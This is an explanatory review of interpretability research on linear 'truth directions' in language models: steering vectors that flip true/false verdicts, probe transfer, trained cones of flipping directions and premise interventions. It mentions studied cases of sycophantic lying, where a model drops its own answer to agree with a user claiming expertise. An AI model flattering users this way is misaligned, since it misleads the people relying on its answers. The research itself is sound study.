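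A made-up example shows what else is needed. Let the difference of means be (1, 3) for larger_than and (1, −3) for smaller_than, where the first coordinate is truth. The average is (1, 0). Suppose the verdict on a Spanish translation responds to the first coordinate plus half the second:

| Vector added | Movement along truth | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| larger_than, (1, 3) | 1 | 2.5 |
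| smaller_than, (1, −3) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both, (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 |

The combined vector is the purest truth direction of the three, and probably the best classifier, since variation in the second coordinate no longer affects its scores. Yet it shifts the verdict less than half as much as the larger_than vector does. On this account, the larger_than vector worked so well in the 13B model partly because of something other than truth.

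It isn't clear what that something would be. The order of the two numbers fits the pattern, because the first number is bigger in every true larger_than statement and every false smaller_than statement, but there is no obvious reason why numerical order should affect a verdict on Spanish vocabulary. Polarity is another candidate, if the model treated "smaller" as a kind of negated "larger". Bürger and colleagues found no sign of that in LLaMA3-8B, where both number datasets separate along $t_G$ and not along $t_P$, though LLaMA-2-13B may differ.

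Marks and Tegmark don't report NIEs for smaller_than alone, which would be the natural check. If the NIE of an averaged vector were the average of the separate vectors' NIEs, the smaller_than vector would have NIEs of about −0.19 for false→true and 0.27 for true→false in the 13B model, against 0.65 and 1.05 in the 70B model. NIEs don't average this neatly, so these are rough guesses, but a vector that works in the 70B model and does almost nothing in the 13B model would be easy to recognise. Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced only the intervention with cities and neg_cities, so their work doesn't confirm the anomaly.

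### Layers, tasks and instructions

Transfer also depends on where in the model the direction comes from and on the task the model was performing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, using four Llama and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their results all concern classification or the angles between directions. They didn't intervene on the models or analyse the models' answers, so their findings only suggest where flips might fail.

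When a separate logistic-regression probe is trained on cities at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes from layer 4 onwards classify other statements about cities almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on neg_cities is close to 0. By the middle layers, such probes classify both datasets well.

Poulis and colleagues trace the change to the two directions Bürger and colleagues described. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 33%. In later layers, $t_G$ dominates and $t_P$ fades. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition across the model's layers rather than a fixed property of how the model represents truth.

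Some interventions, such as Marks and Tegmark's, use one vector at several layers. If the model's truth direction changes across layers, a vector from the last of those layers will fit the earlier ones less well, and a vector learned from the cities dataset at an early layer will be a poor choice for negated statements. Classification results alone can't show how much either problem would weaken a flip.

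The kind of task has an effect as well. Poulis and colleagues used statements that take increasing amounts of work to check, including these:

| Kind of statement | Example | Where true and false statements separate |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers |
| Counting | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late layers |
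| One arithmetic operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late layers |
| Three arithmetic operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | Late layers, and only partly |

At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, their negations and pairs of them joined by "and". Marks and Tegmark also found transfer from numbers to Spanish words. Transfer to harder statements was much worse. A probe trained on counting over two cities, which the model can do by checking two facts, scored 0.57 on counting over five, barely better than chance. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the transferred direction did not capture.

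An intervention at a layer chosen using statements about cities might come before the model has computed whether an arithmetic or counting statement is true. To test transfer fairly, researchers would have to search for the best layer again for each kind of statement.

Adding an instruction to the prompt poses the most direct challenge to the usual procedure. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was included. The result held when both prompts ended with a full stop, so the change from a full stop to a colon at the end of the prompt doesn't explain it.

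Marks and Tegmark estimated θ from bare statements, then added it in a prompt where solved examples had already set up the task of judging truth. This produced NIEs of 0.85 and 0.97, whereas adding θ should have had very little effect if the relevant direction had turned by 90° between the two settings.

Part of the answer may be that a large angle between two logistic-regression directions is weak evidence that they represent different things. Ying and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how well a probe trained on one dataset classifies another. The ordinary cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A cosine that takes the test data into account explained 98%:

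$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have unrelated weights along the thousands of remaining directions, which makes their ordinary cosine close to zero, and still classify every statement the same way. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, $\Sigma w_B$ is the pattern for the filter $w_B$, so the numerator measures how strongly probe A responds to probe B's pattern.

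### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues used this measure in a larger study of how broadly truth directions apply. Their *Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is that a model contains some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. They collected five kinds of statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also included cases of sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

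Probes trained on any of the five kinds classified the other four well. They were close to chance on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so the failures didn't rule out a general direction.

To isolate directions at the two ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues trained a probe $w$ on all domains together and then deleted its direction from every activation:

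$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

They trained a new probe on the altered activations, deleted its direction too, and repeated this several times. Each of these probes is a domain-general direction. After these deletions, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

They then added one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones in the experiment on factual questions described earlier, multiplying each direction by −2. (The minus sign presumably reflects which class their probes counted as positive.) A positive change in log-probability favours the correct answer over the wrong one:

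| Direction | Average change | Change where the model was already most confident in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | +0.05 | About +0.10 |
| Domain-general | −0.07 | About −0.11 |

These changes are not flips. The model switches its preference from the wrong answer to the correct one only if the difference in log-probability crosses zero. A change of 0.05 is enough only if the difference starts between −0.05 and 0, where the correct answer already has at least 48.7% of the two answers' combined probability. Where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, a change of 0.1 in either direction can't alter its preference. Even a switch in preference wouldn't guarantee a different response, since the model could still give a third answer.

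For comparison, when Marks and Tegmark subtracted their vector in the original LLaMA-13B, the average verdict on true statements went from 77% TRUE to 92% FALSE. That is a change of about 3.6 in the log of the TRUE-to-FALSE ratio, roughly 70 times the average effect of the domain-specific directions. The tasks are too different for the factor of 70 to mean much, but the effects in the two papers are clearly of different kinds.

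The most effective domain-specific directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the correct answer roughly unchanged. The general direction raised both probabilities, but raised that of the wrong answer more.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the questions favoured the domain-specific directions, because most of these come from factual data, while the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. In support of this, the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. They also suggest that a general direction may be only a combination of domain-specific ones, and that the model may not use it even though a probe can find it. If so, general directions would be useful for monitoring a model but much less useful for changing its answers.

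*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which isn't specifically about truth, describes one way this could happen. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the model's output as an approximately linear function $C$ of an intermediate activation $h$, so that adding a direction $d$ gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

The steering effect then depends on $C(d)$, the effect of the direction on the output tokens. A direction can separate two groups of activations perfectly and still have a small $C(d)$. Across five models, the size of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with a measure of how accessible a concept is to this kind of linear readout. The account fits interventions near the final answer best. At the end of a statement, a truth direction first has to influence other tokens through the attention layers, which a linear readout at one position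 does not capture.

The evidence against general directions is weak. Ying and colleagues report the comparison for only one model, one layer and one strength, and the average effects are tiny for both types of direction. Their directions are also the weights of logistic regressions, which often make poor vectors to add. A difference-of-means direction computed over all their domains and tested on TRUE and FALSE verdicts could give a different result. Their finding is also compatible with the transfer from cities to Spanish words, because both datasets are factual and a direction of intermediate generality could cover them.

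### Transfer to other situations and to reasoning

A direction learned in one situation can also work in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* fitted one direction on "ally" trials and another on a mixture of conditions, then added each in a setting where the model's instructions affected whether it answered truthfully. On the 504 trials where the true answer was 1, reversing the sign of the ally direction while keeping its strength the same raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432. Doing the same with the mixed direction raised it only from 185 to 264.

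The ally direction seems to transfer far better, but an experiment with Gemma gives reason for caution. Whenever the ally direction changed the results there, it made the model more truthful on trials where one answer was true and less truthful on trials where the other was. A vector that favoured the answer 1 would have done the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* concludes that this pattern can't distinguish a truth feature from a bias towards one answer. A strong effect on new data therefore doesn't guarantee that the part of the vector that transferred represents truth.

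Directions for correct reasoning have done worse so far. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested vectors from three methods, at several token positions, on 512 arithmetic problems. Some answers became correct and others became wrong, with no consistent improvement. Applying the vectors more frequently changed more answers, but mainly increased the number that got worse. This task is much harder than flipping FALSE to TRUE, which only requires changing a judgment. A correct final answer requires a particular number, and moving the activations towards "correct" doesn't specify which one.

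## Flips in newer models, and along more than one direction

All the NIEs above come from LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023. Two later papers report flip rates for newer models from several developers. In most of those models, a single direction switched nearly every answer. However, the tasks differ from Marks and Tegmark's, and a switched answer means something different.

### Four newer models, with and without context

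Adarsh and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The claims they used are much less tidy than the curated statements. Some come from fact-checks on politics, science and geography, and others concern film plots, general knowledge, or whether a bill matters to a particular company. Each claim has a paragraph of context, such as a plot synopsis, which the prompt can include or leave out.

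The prompt instructs the model to support or refute the claim, rather than asking for its own judgment, and the model answers Yes or No accordingly. Adarsh and colleagues kept only the claims on which the model followed every version of the prompt. They counted an answer as true if it supported a true claim or refuted a false one, and computed the difference of means between true and false answers. When the added vector switched an answer, it therefore made the model go against its instructions, which is quite different from changing a judgment the model had reached by itself.

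Three of the models switched almost every time. SmolLM3 switched 100% of its answers on all eight datasets, with and without context. Mistral-Nemo switched at least 98% everywhere. Llama's only rate below 100% was the 71% mentioned earlier, for political claims without context. Qwen was much weaker:

| Dataset | Subject of the claims | Qwen3-4B, without context | Qwen3-4B, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
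| Borderlines | Geography | 58% | 50% |
| Politifact | Politics | 59% | 43% |
| ScienceFeedback | Science | 93% | 90% |
| MF2 | Film plots | 92% | 83% |
| CL-Bill | Bills and companies | 45% | 33% |
| CL-Company | Bills and companies | 98% | 48% |
| ConflictQA-Parametric | General knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| ConflictQA-Counter | General knowledge | 57% | 11% |

Qwen's average falls from 75% without context to 57% with it. The lowest rate, 11%, is for claims whose context contradicts what the model learned in training. Random answers would give a much higher rate, so the model mostly stuck to its instructed answer.

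Qwen's rates may be too low, even as best cases. With context, its best strength was 50 on all eight datasets, and no model's best strength was above 50 on any dataset, so the search may have stopped there. If it did, a higher strength might have switched more answers.

The two ConflictQA rows suggest that other details matter too. Both sets have 1,244 claims made from the same collection of questions, and by design they differ in the context paragraph. But even when the prompt leaves the context out, Qwen's rates are 100% and 57%. If the claims are the same, the gap must come from something else, such as which claims passed the filter or how they were split between the training and test sets. The drop from 57% to 11% is therefore weak evidence that contradictory context makes an answer harder to flip.

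High flip rates in this experiment could be evidence that the vector does more than make "Yes" more likely. Adarsh and colleagues describe a positive push as going towards truth and a negative one as going towards falsehood. If they pushed false answers towards truth and true answers towards falsehood, a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would switch both Yes and No answers to every true claim and neither answer to any false claim, giving a rate of 50% on a balanced dataset. A rate of 100% would require later layers to combine the push with the truth value of the claim, because "more true" means Yes for a true claim and No for a false one.

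That argument depends on how they chose the sign of the push, but their tables give only absolute strengths. If they counted a switch under either sign, a plain "Yes" vector could also reach 100%. The argument also depends on the balance of the data, since a dataset of mostly true claims would leave a Yes-minus-No component in the difference of means.

Adarsh and colleagues also measured the angle between the truth vector from prompts with context and the one from prompts without it. The angle is close to 90° in early layers, shrinks sharply in the middle layers, and on some datasets grows again later. Llama's best layers for switching answers, 12 to 15, fall where the angle is shrinking. Qwen's best layers were 12 to 16, but its angle stays near 90° until about layers 14 to 16, so most of its interventions came before the angle began to shrink or just as it did. At layers where the angle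 is still large, a vector from prompts without context would probably be a poor choice for prompts with context, although the paper compares these vectors only by their geometry.

### Training several directions to flip the answer

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues trained vectors specifically to change the model's answer. They adapted a method that Wollschläger and colleagues had developed to study how models refuse requests. It looks for several mutually perpendicular vectors that all have the desired effect, and whose mixtures have it too. The mixtures

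$$v = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

form a cone, where $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the perpendicular vectors, each of length 1. With $k = 1$, the cone is a single direction.

This task is closer to the original experiment than the task with instructed answers. The models must answer Yes or No to whether a statement is factually accurate. The statements are simple ones about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion.

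Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\,\text{mean}_{\text{false}} \log P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{add } v)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}} = -\,\text{mean}_{\text{true}} \log\,[\,1 - P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{remove } v)\,]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{mean}_{\text{other}}\; D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_v)$$

The first loss is small when adding $v$ makes the model answer Yes to false statements. The second is small when removing $v$ makes it answer No to true ones. Removal deletes the activation's component along $v$ at every token and layer. The third loss penalises changes to 30-token continuations of unrelated instructions from the Alpaca dataset, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions, $p_0$, and its predictions under the intervention, $p_v$.

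Yu and colleagues also restricted the answer to Yes or No by ruling out every other token. This gives a clean score for each answer, but it can hide damage. If an intervention left Yes with a probability of 1%, No with 2% and unrelated words with 97%, the forced answer would still be No two times out of three. Without the restriction, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". Yu and colleagues take this as a hint that the vectors represent something more general than the English words. It also shows that the interventions sometimes changed the language of the answer, although nobody had trained them to do that.

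To test a cone, they drew 64 random mixtures of its vectors and averaged the results. They define the switching rate as the share of correctly answered prompts whose answer becomes wrong after removal:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
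| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

A single direction is enough to flip judgments in all five models. Even Qwen2.5-3B reaches 98.6%, so the weak results in Qwen3-4B don't seem typical of the Qwen family, although the statements and interventions also differ. In the two smallest models, the rate drops sharply once the cone has more than one or two dimensions.

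It isn't entirely clear what the first column measures. The paper labels it "DIM", its abbreviation for difference in means, but also describes training cones of every size from one to five, and a cone of size one is a single direction. If the single directions are differences of means, rates near 100% would extend Marks and Tegmark's finding to five newer models. If the researchers trained the directions to switch answers, high rates would be much less surprising.

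The side effects on other prompts were small. The divergence, averaged over 200 Alpaca prompts, was between 0.026 and 0.045 in the four models for which the paper reports it. For comparison, shifting the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to 64–36 gives a divergence of about 0.04. But Yu and colleagues chose prompts unlikely to involve disputed facts, such as requests to summarise or rewrite a text, so the measurement doesn't show whether the model could still answer other factual questions normally.

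### What a cone of flipping directions shows

The difference of means is computed from activations alone, without using the model's answers, so adding it might not have flipped the model's verdicts. When it does, that is stronger evidence about how the model judges statements than a flip caused by a vector trained to change the answer. The trained vector shows that pushing the model along that direction can change its answer, but the model may never use the direction when it judges a statement normally.

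The removal test doesn't settle this, because removing a direction can shift activations by much more than the difference between true and false statements. Suppose activations along some direction average 5.1 for true statements and 4.9 for false ones. Removing the direction shifts the activation for a typical true statement by −5.1, about 25 times the difference of 0.2. That shift could change the model's answer whether or not the model uses the difference.

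The switching rate wouldn't show this. The training objective applies removals to true statements, where the correct answer is Yes, so an intervention that made the model answer No to everything would score 100%. The paper gives no separate rate for making the model answer Yes to false statements, which was harder in Marks and Tegmark's results. Yu and colleagues also got their best results at the final token, where a vector may partly represent the answer itself.

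A cone with many dimensions doesn't imply that the model represents truth in many ways. Suppose the answer depends only on how far an activation lies along one direction, $g$. One can choose five mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $g$. Adding enough of any one of them flips the answer by moving the activation along $g$. Any mixture with nonnegative weights also works, because the contributions along $g$ add up. A researcher would then find a five-dimensional cone of flipping directions in a model that uses only one direction.

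Removing a random mixture of these five vectors would usually work as well, because a typical mixture has a cosine of about 0.9 with $g$, so removing it takes away roughly four-fifths of the component along $g$. The high rates in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are compatible with this explanation, and also with Yu and colleagues' view that several directions separately influence the answer. Separate rates for each perpendicular vector would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the table averages over mixtures.

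The decline in Gemma-2-2B may also have a simple cause. If only one of the cone's $k$ perpendicular vectors matters, removing a random mixture takes away on average $1/k$ of the component along that vector, or a half in two dimensions, a third in three and a fifth in five. The answers would then switch less often as the cone grows. Yu and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the extra dimensions pick up unrelated features and dilute the effect.

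The irregular rates in Qwen2.5-3B are probably due more to the optimiser's search than to the model. The four-dimensional cone switches 78.9% of answers, while the two-dimensional cone switches only 45.1%. But every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones, so there was very likely a better pair of vectors that the optimiser did not find.

### Cosines that are too small

Yu and colleagues compared the vectors in each cone with the difference of means. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the first vector and the difference of means is 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the size of the cone, and for every other vector it is below $10^{-8}$ in absolute value. They conclude that the difference of means captures only part of how the model represents truth, and that the other vectors encode additional structure.

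Cosines this small can't be a discovery about the model. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but their cosine still typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.017 for Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, and 0.021 for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304. The table contains ten cosines below $10^{-8}$ in size, and the probability that any given random cosine is that small is less than one in a million.

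A cosine around $10^{-9}$ is about what rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic leave when the exact answer is zero. Most likely, some step in constructing the cones made every vector after the first perpendicular to the difference of means. In that case, the zeros result from the procedure and aren't evidence that truth has several dimensions. Other slips in the paper also call for some caution. For instance, a second table of cosines is for "Qwen-2.5-9B", which isn't one of the models tested.

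The first vector's cosine is more informative because it is well above chance. It corresponds to an angle of 77° to 83°, so this vector is mostly perpendicular to the difference of means. If the other vectors are exactly perpendicular to the difference of means, a typical mixture in the five-dimensional cone has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Removing such mixtures still switched 97.3% of Gemma-2-9B's answers, so evidently some ways of changing an answer hardly involve the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with a different Gemma model also found an effect that movement along the difference of means couldn't explain.

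Yu and colleagues tried the same method on whether film reviews are positive or negative, and couldn't find a meaningful cone. This is weak evidence that optimisation doesn't automatically find several directions that control an answer. They give few details of the attempt, so it may have failed for an unrelated reason.

Models may also use extra directions for different kinds of facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent study of fourteen models with up to about 3 billion parameters, compared a single direction with a probe that uses the whole activation. On 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.94 and the full probe 0.99. On a mixture of two very different datasets, the single direction fell much further behind, with 0.64 against the probe's 0.84.

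Vicidomini also intervened on the models, but measured how easily truth could be read from later activations instead of asking for verdicts. In the layers just after truth is easiest to read, he removed the part of the MLPs' output along the truth direction. Truth became easier to read in 17 of 18 cases, by an average of 0.014 in AUROC, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. So these MLPs partly write against the truth direction, and might weaken a vector added earlier. But the effect is probably too small to explain why some answers are hard to switch.

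### Larger models and reasoning models

These are the models in the main experiments that swapped activations or used a truth direction to change a judgment:

| Experiment | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-13B, LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-2-70B | Average TRUE/FALSE verdict |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | TRUE/FALSE verdict after a swap |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B), Gemma-2 (2B, 9B) | Yes/No answer after removal |
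| Adarsh and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B | Instructed Yes/No answer |

LLaMA-2-70B is the only one with more than 14 billion parameters, and it is among the oldest. These experiments require access to a model's activations, so outside groups can run them only on models with public weights. Larger models also need far more computing power.

Model size doesn't predict the results within this range. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, switched more reliably than Qwen3 with 4 billion, and about as reliably as Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, size mattered only for cones with several dimensions.

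Related work suggests that larger models may be harder to flip by accident. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied answers that models had settled on before writing out their reasoning. Pushing the activations along a direction for the opposite answer flipped the final answer more often than pushing along a perpendicular direction, though the perpendicular push also had an effect. The difference was clearest in the two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The answer direction worked about equally well in models of every size, but the perpendicular push had less effect on the larger ones. A flip along a truth direction is therefore stronger evidence that the direction itself matters if arbitrary pushes have little effect on the model.

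Effects are usually much smaller when the model has to produce its own answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for correct answers on 200 questions and tested it on 617 others, in six models trained to follow instructions. In all six, pushing along this direction had an effect that random and perpendicular directions of the same strength did not. The paper puts this effect at 4 percentage points or more. That figure compares the strongest pushes forward and backward along the direction, and it is still well short of switching every answer.

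Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are almost untested. Adarsh and colleagues list them as an open question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* includes one, and the model's flip rates were low on every dataset, both for the answer direction and for the perpendicular one. The model may have worked out the answer again while reasoning, or the pushes may have been too weak for it. The answer direction represented the answer the model was about to give, so a truth direction could behave differently.

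## Whether a flipped statement changes judgments of related statements

Someone who came to believe that Chicago is in Canada would probably also stop believing that it is in Illinois. Flipping a model's verdict on one statement doesn't show that its related judgments change too, because the added vector might affect only that one answer. A stronger test is to alter the model's representation of one statement and then check its judgment of another that logically depends on it. If the intervention changes what the model represents as true, the second judgment should shift to be consistent with the altered first statement.

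Schouten, Bloem and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024; revised version published 2025). They argue that a probe can't be measuring a model's beliefs if the probe's outputs for related sentences are logically inconsistent.

### Moving a premise and reading a hypothesis

The test uses EntailmentBank, a dataset that links grade-school science questions to the facts needed to answer them. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with December and June as the possible answers. The prompt then gives two premises, which are that the statements "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and "December is during the winter for New York" are each correct. It ends with a hypothesis that one of the two answers is correct or incorrect. The premises entail the hypothesis that December is the correct answer and contradict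 the hypothesis that June is.

Schouten and colleagues negated premises by changing "is correct" to "is incorrect". Inserting "not" into the statement can negate only part of it. For example, "four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children.

They measured the model's judgment with a truth probe at the full stop after the hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a version ending in "correct", $h^+$, and one ending in "incorrect", $h^-$, and the score combines the two:

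$$p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,p(h^+) + 1 - p(h^-)\,]$$

The intervention on LLaMA-2-13B then goes as follows:

1. Take a truth direction from one of the probes and scale it to the distance between the mean activations of true and false statements.
2. Run the model on a prompt with affirmed premises. In layers 8 to 14, subtract the direction at the word "correct" and the full stop that close each premise.
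3. Leave the activations at the hypothesis alone, and read $p(h)$ there with the same direction.
4. Compare the result with $p(h)$ from a run without the subtraction.

With negated premises, the direction is added in step 2 instead. The choice of layers and tokens comes from the first version of Marks and Tegmark's paper.

In the New York example, the subtraction should make the model treat "December is during the winter for New York" as less true. This weakens the support for December as the answer and the evidence against June, so the first hypothesis should become less probable and the second more probable. The subtraction does not directly alter the tokens of either hypothesis, so any change must reach them through the attention layers.

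### How far the hypotheses moved

When Schouten and colleagues shifted affirmed premises backwards along the truth direction, the probability of entailed hypotheses fell and the probability of contradicted hypotheses rose, as expected. The largest change was a drop of around ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses.

Ten points is easier to judge next to the effect of changing the text itself. These are average probabilities without any intervention, from a difference-of-means probe at layer 15 of the same model:

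| Premises in the prompt | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Negated | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the premises lowers the average for entailed hypotheses by 26 points, so the intervention had at most about two-fifths of the effect of editing the words. This comparison is rough because the intervention's ten-point drop may come from another layer or probe. Still, the effect is much weaker than the NIE of 0.85 for verdicts on the altered statement itself.

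Schouten and colleagues compared three kinds of direction. Besides the difference of means and logistic regression, they used Contrast Consistent Reflection (CCR), their own variant of contrast-consistent search. It needs no labels, only the activations $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each statement, and it looks for the unit vector $\hat\theta$ that minimises the average of

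$$\|x^+ - (I - 2\hat\theta\hat\theta^\top)\,x^-\|^2$$

The matrix in brackets reflects $x^-$ in the plane perpendicular to $\hat\theta$, so the method chooses $\hat\theta$ to make the two versions as close to mirror images as possible. In the expanded expression, only the term $4(\hat\theta \cdot x^+)(\hat\theta \cdot x^-)$ depends on $\hat\theta$. CCR therefore picks the direction along which the two versions lie most strongly on opposite sides.

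The logistic-regression direction had a smaller effect than either of the other two, which matches the results on direct verdicts. Vector length can't explain the difference here, because Schouten and colleagues gave every direction the same length. But they also measured each result along the same direction they had moved, so the logistic-regression direction could either have less effect when moved at the premise or pick up less of the change at the hypothesis.

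### What else could produce these shifts

The two hypotheses move in opposite directions, so attention cannot merely be copying the subtracted vector from the premises to the hypothesis. That would make both hypotheses look less true. The formula for $p(h)$ also guards against this effect, because a shift that lowers $p(h^+)$ and $p(h^-)$ equally cancels out.

Damage to the premises is harder to rule out. If the subtraction made the premises unreadable, the model would have to judge both hypotheses without them. The entailed hypothesis would fall from 0.85 towards 0.50, and the contradicted one would rise from 0.16 towards 0.50. Schouten and colleagues found this same pattern, which could therefore arise without the model treating any premise as false.

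The version with negated premises can separate the two explanations. An entailed hypothesis starts at 0.59 in this version. If adding the direction makes the model treat the premises as true, that score should rise towards 0.85, whereas damage should lower it towards 0.50. Schouten and colleagues ran this version, but the 2024 text shows the result only in a chart, without giving numbers or discussing it, so the evidence they do describe comes from the less informative half of the experiment.

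A random vector of the same length would be another good control. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) includes one in a similar test on models that make recommendations based on beliefs about four features. The experimenters averaged the activations from 500 examples in which a given belief was strong and patched the average into other runs. They gave equal weight to whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different one and whether it stayed the same otherwise. The random vector barely changed the answers, so merely disturbing the activations couldn't account for the effect of the injected belief.

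The model might also respond to a false premise without drawing any inference from it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer toy transformer that develops a truth direction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that has learned this regularity could treat one false premise as a sign that the whole text is unreliable and rely less on all of it. It would then give December less support even if it never connected winter with short days.

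Moving an unrelated premise along the truth direction would test this, since the hypothesis's score shouldn't change if the model is reasoning from the content of the premises. This control is needed because these judgments evidently shift for reasons unrelated to logic, even without any intervention. With the difference-of-means probe from the table, adding irrelevant premises changed the hypothesis's score by 0.59 times as much as adding relevant ones. For a layer-20 probe trained on prompts without premises, the ratio was 1.20.

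### Reading the outcome with the direction that was moved

The experiment shows that a premise's position along a direction influences the hypothesis's position along the same direction. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions causally affect how the model combines a statement with its context. This conclusion concerns the model's internal activations, and they didn't measure whether the intervention also flipped the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect".

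The probability a probe assigns to a statement can differ considerably from the probability in the model's output. Without interventions, on the same prompts with affirmed premises, the difference-of-means probe gave entailed hypotheses an average probability of 0.85, while the model's output gave them 0.61. A ten-point shift in the probe's probability could correspond to a much smaller shift in the model's answers.

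Using one direction for both purposes also makes it unclear what the direction represents. It might represent whether a sentence agrees with what the text has asserted so far. Shifting a premise toward disagreement along this direction would then shift its consequences the same way, and the results would look the same. The table offers some support for this possibility, because negating the premises lowers the score of entailed hypotheses even though the original premises are true. A model that relied only on its own knowledge would score a statement about New York's winter the same whether the prompt called its premise correct or incorrect.

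The direction probably doesn't just represent the word "correct". In the training data, both right and wrong judgments end with that word, so its contribution should largely cancel in the difference of means. But with these premises, it would be hard to tell a direction for truth from a direction for what the text asserts. One could read the hypothesis with a second, separately trained probe or, better, record the model's answers.

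### A direction that changes its effect during a conversation

In the premise experiment, a sentence or two of context changed where a hypothesis lay along the truth direction. A longer context can reverse the order of true and false answers along that direction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this reversal mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that was trained to act as an assistant.

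They wrote yes/no questions, half with the right answer Yes and half with No, and ran the model on each question with both answers. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer word to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the prompt declared that it was "opposite day" and gave two wrong answers as examples, wrong answers moved to the "factual" side of this first direction. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the direction would have to follow the facts whether or not the model was expected to state them.

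This more robust direction still reversed in ordinary conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two prepared scripts as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Right and wrong answers to general questions stayed roughly where they had been. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the wrong answers ended up further along the factual direction than the right ones. The model's actual answers changed in a similar way:

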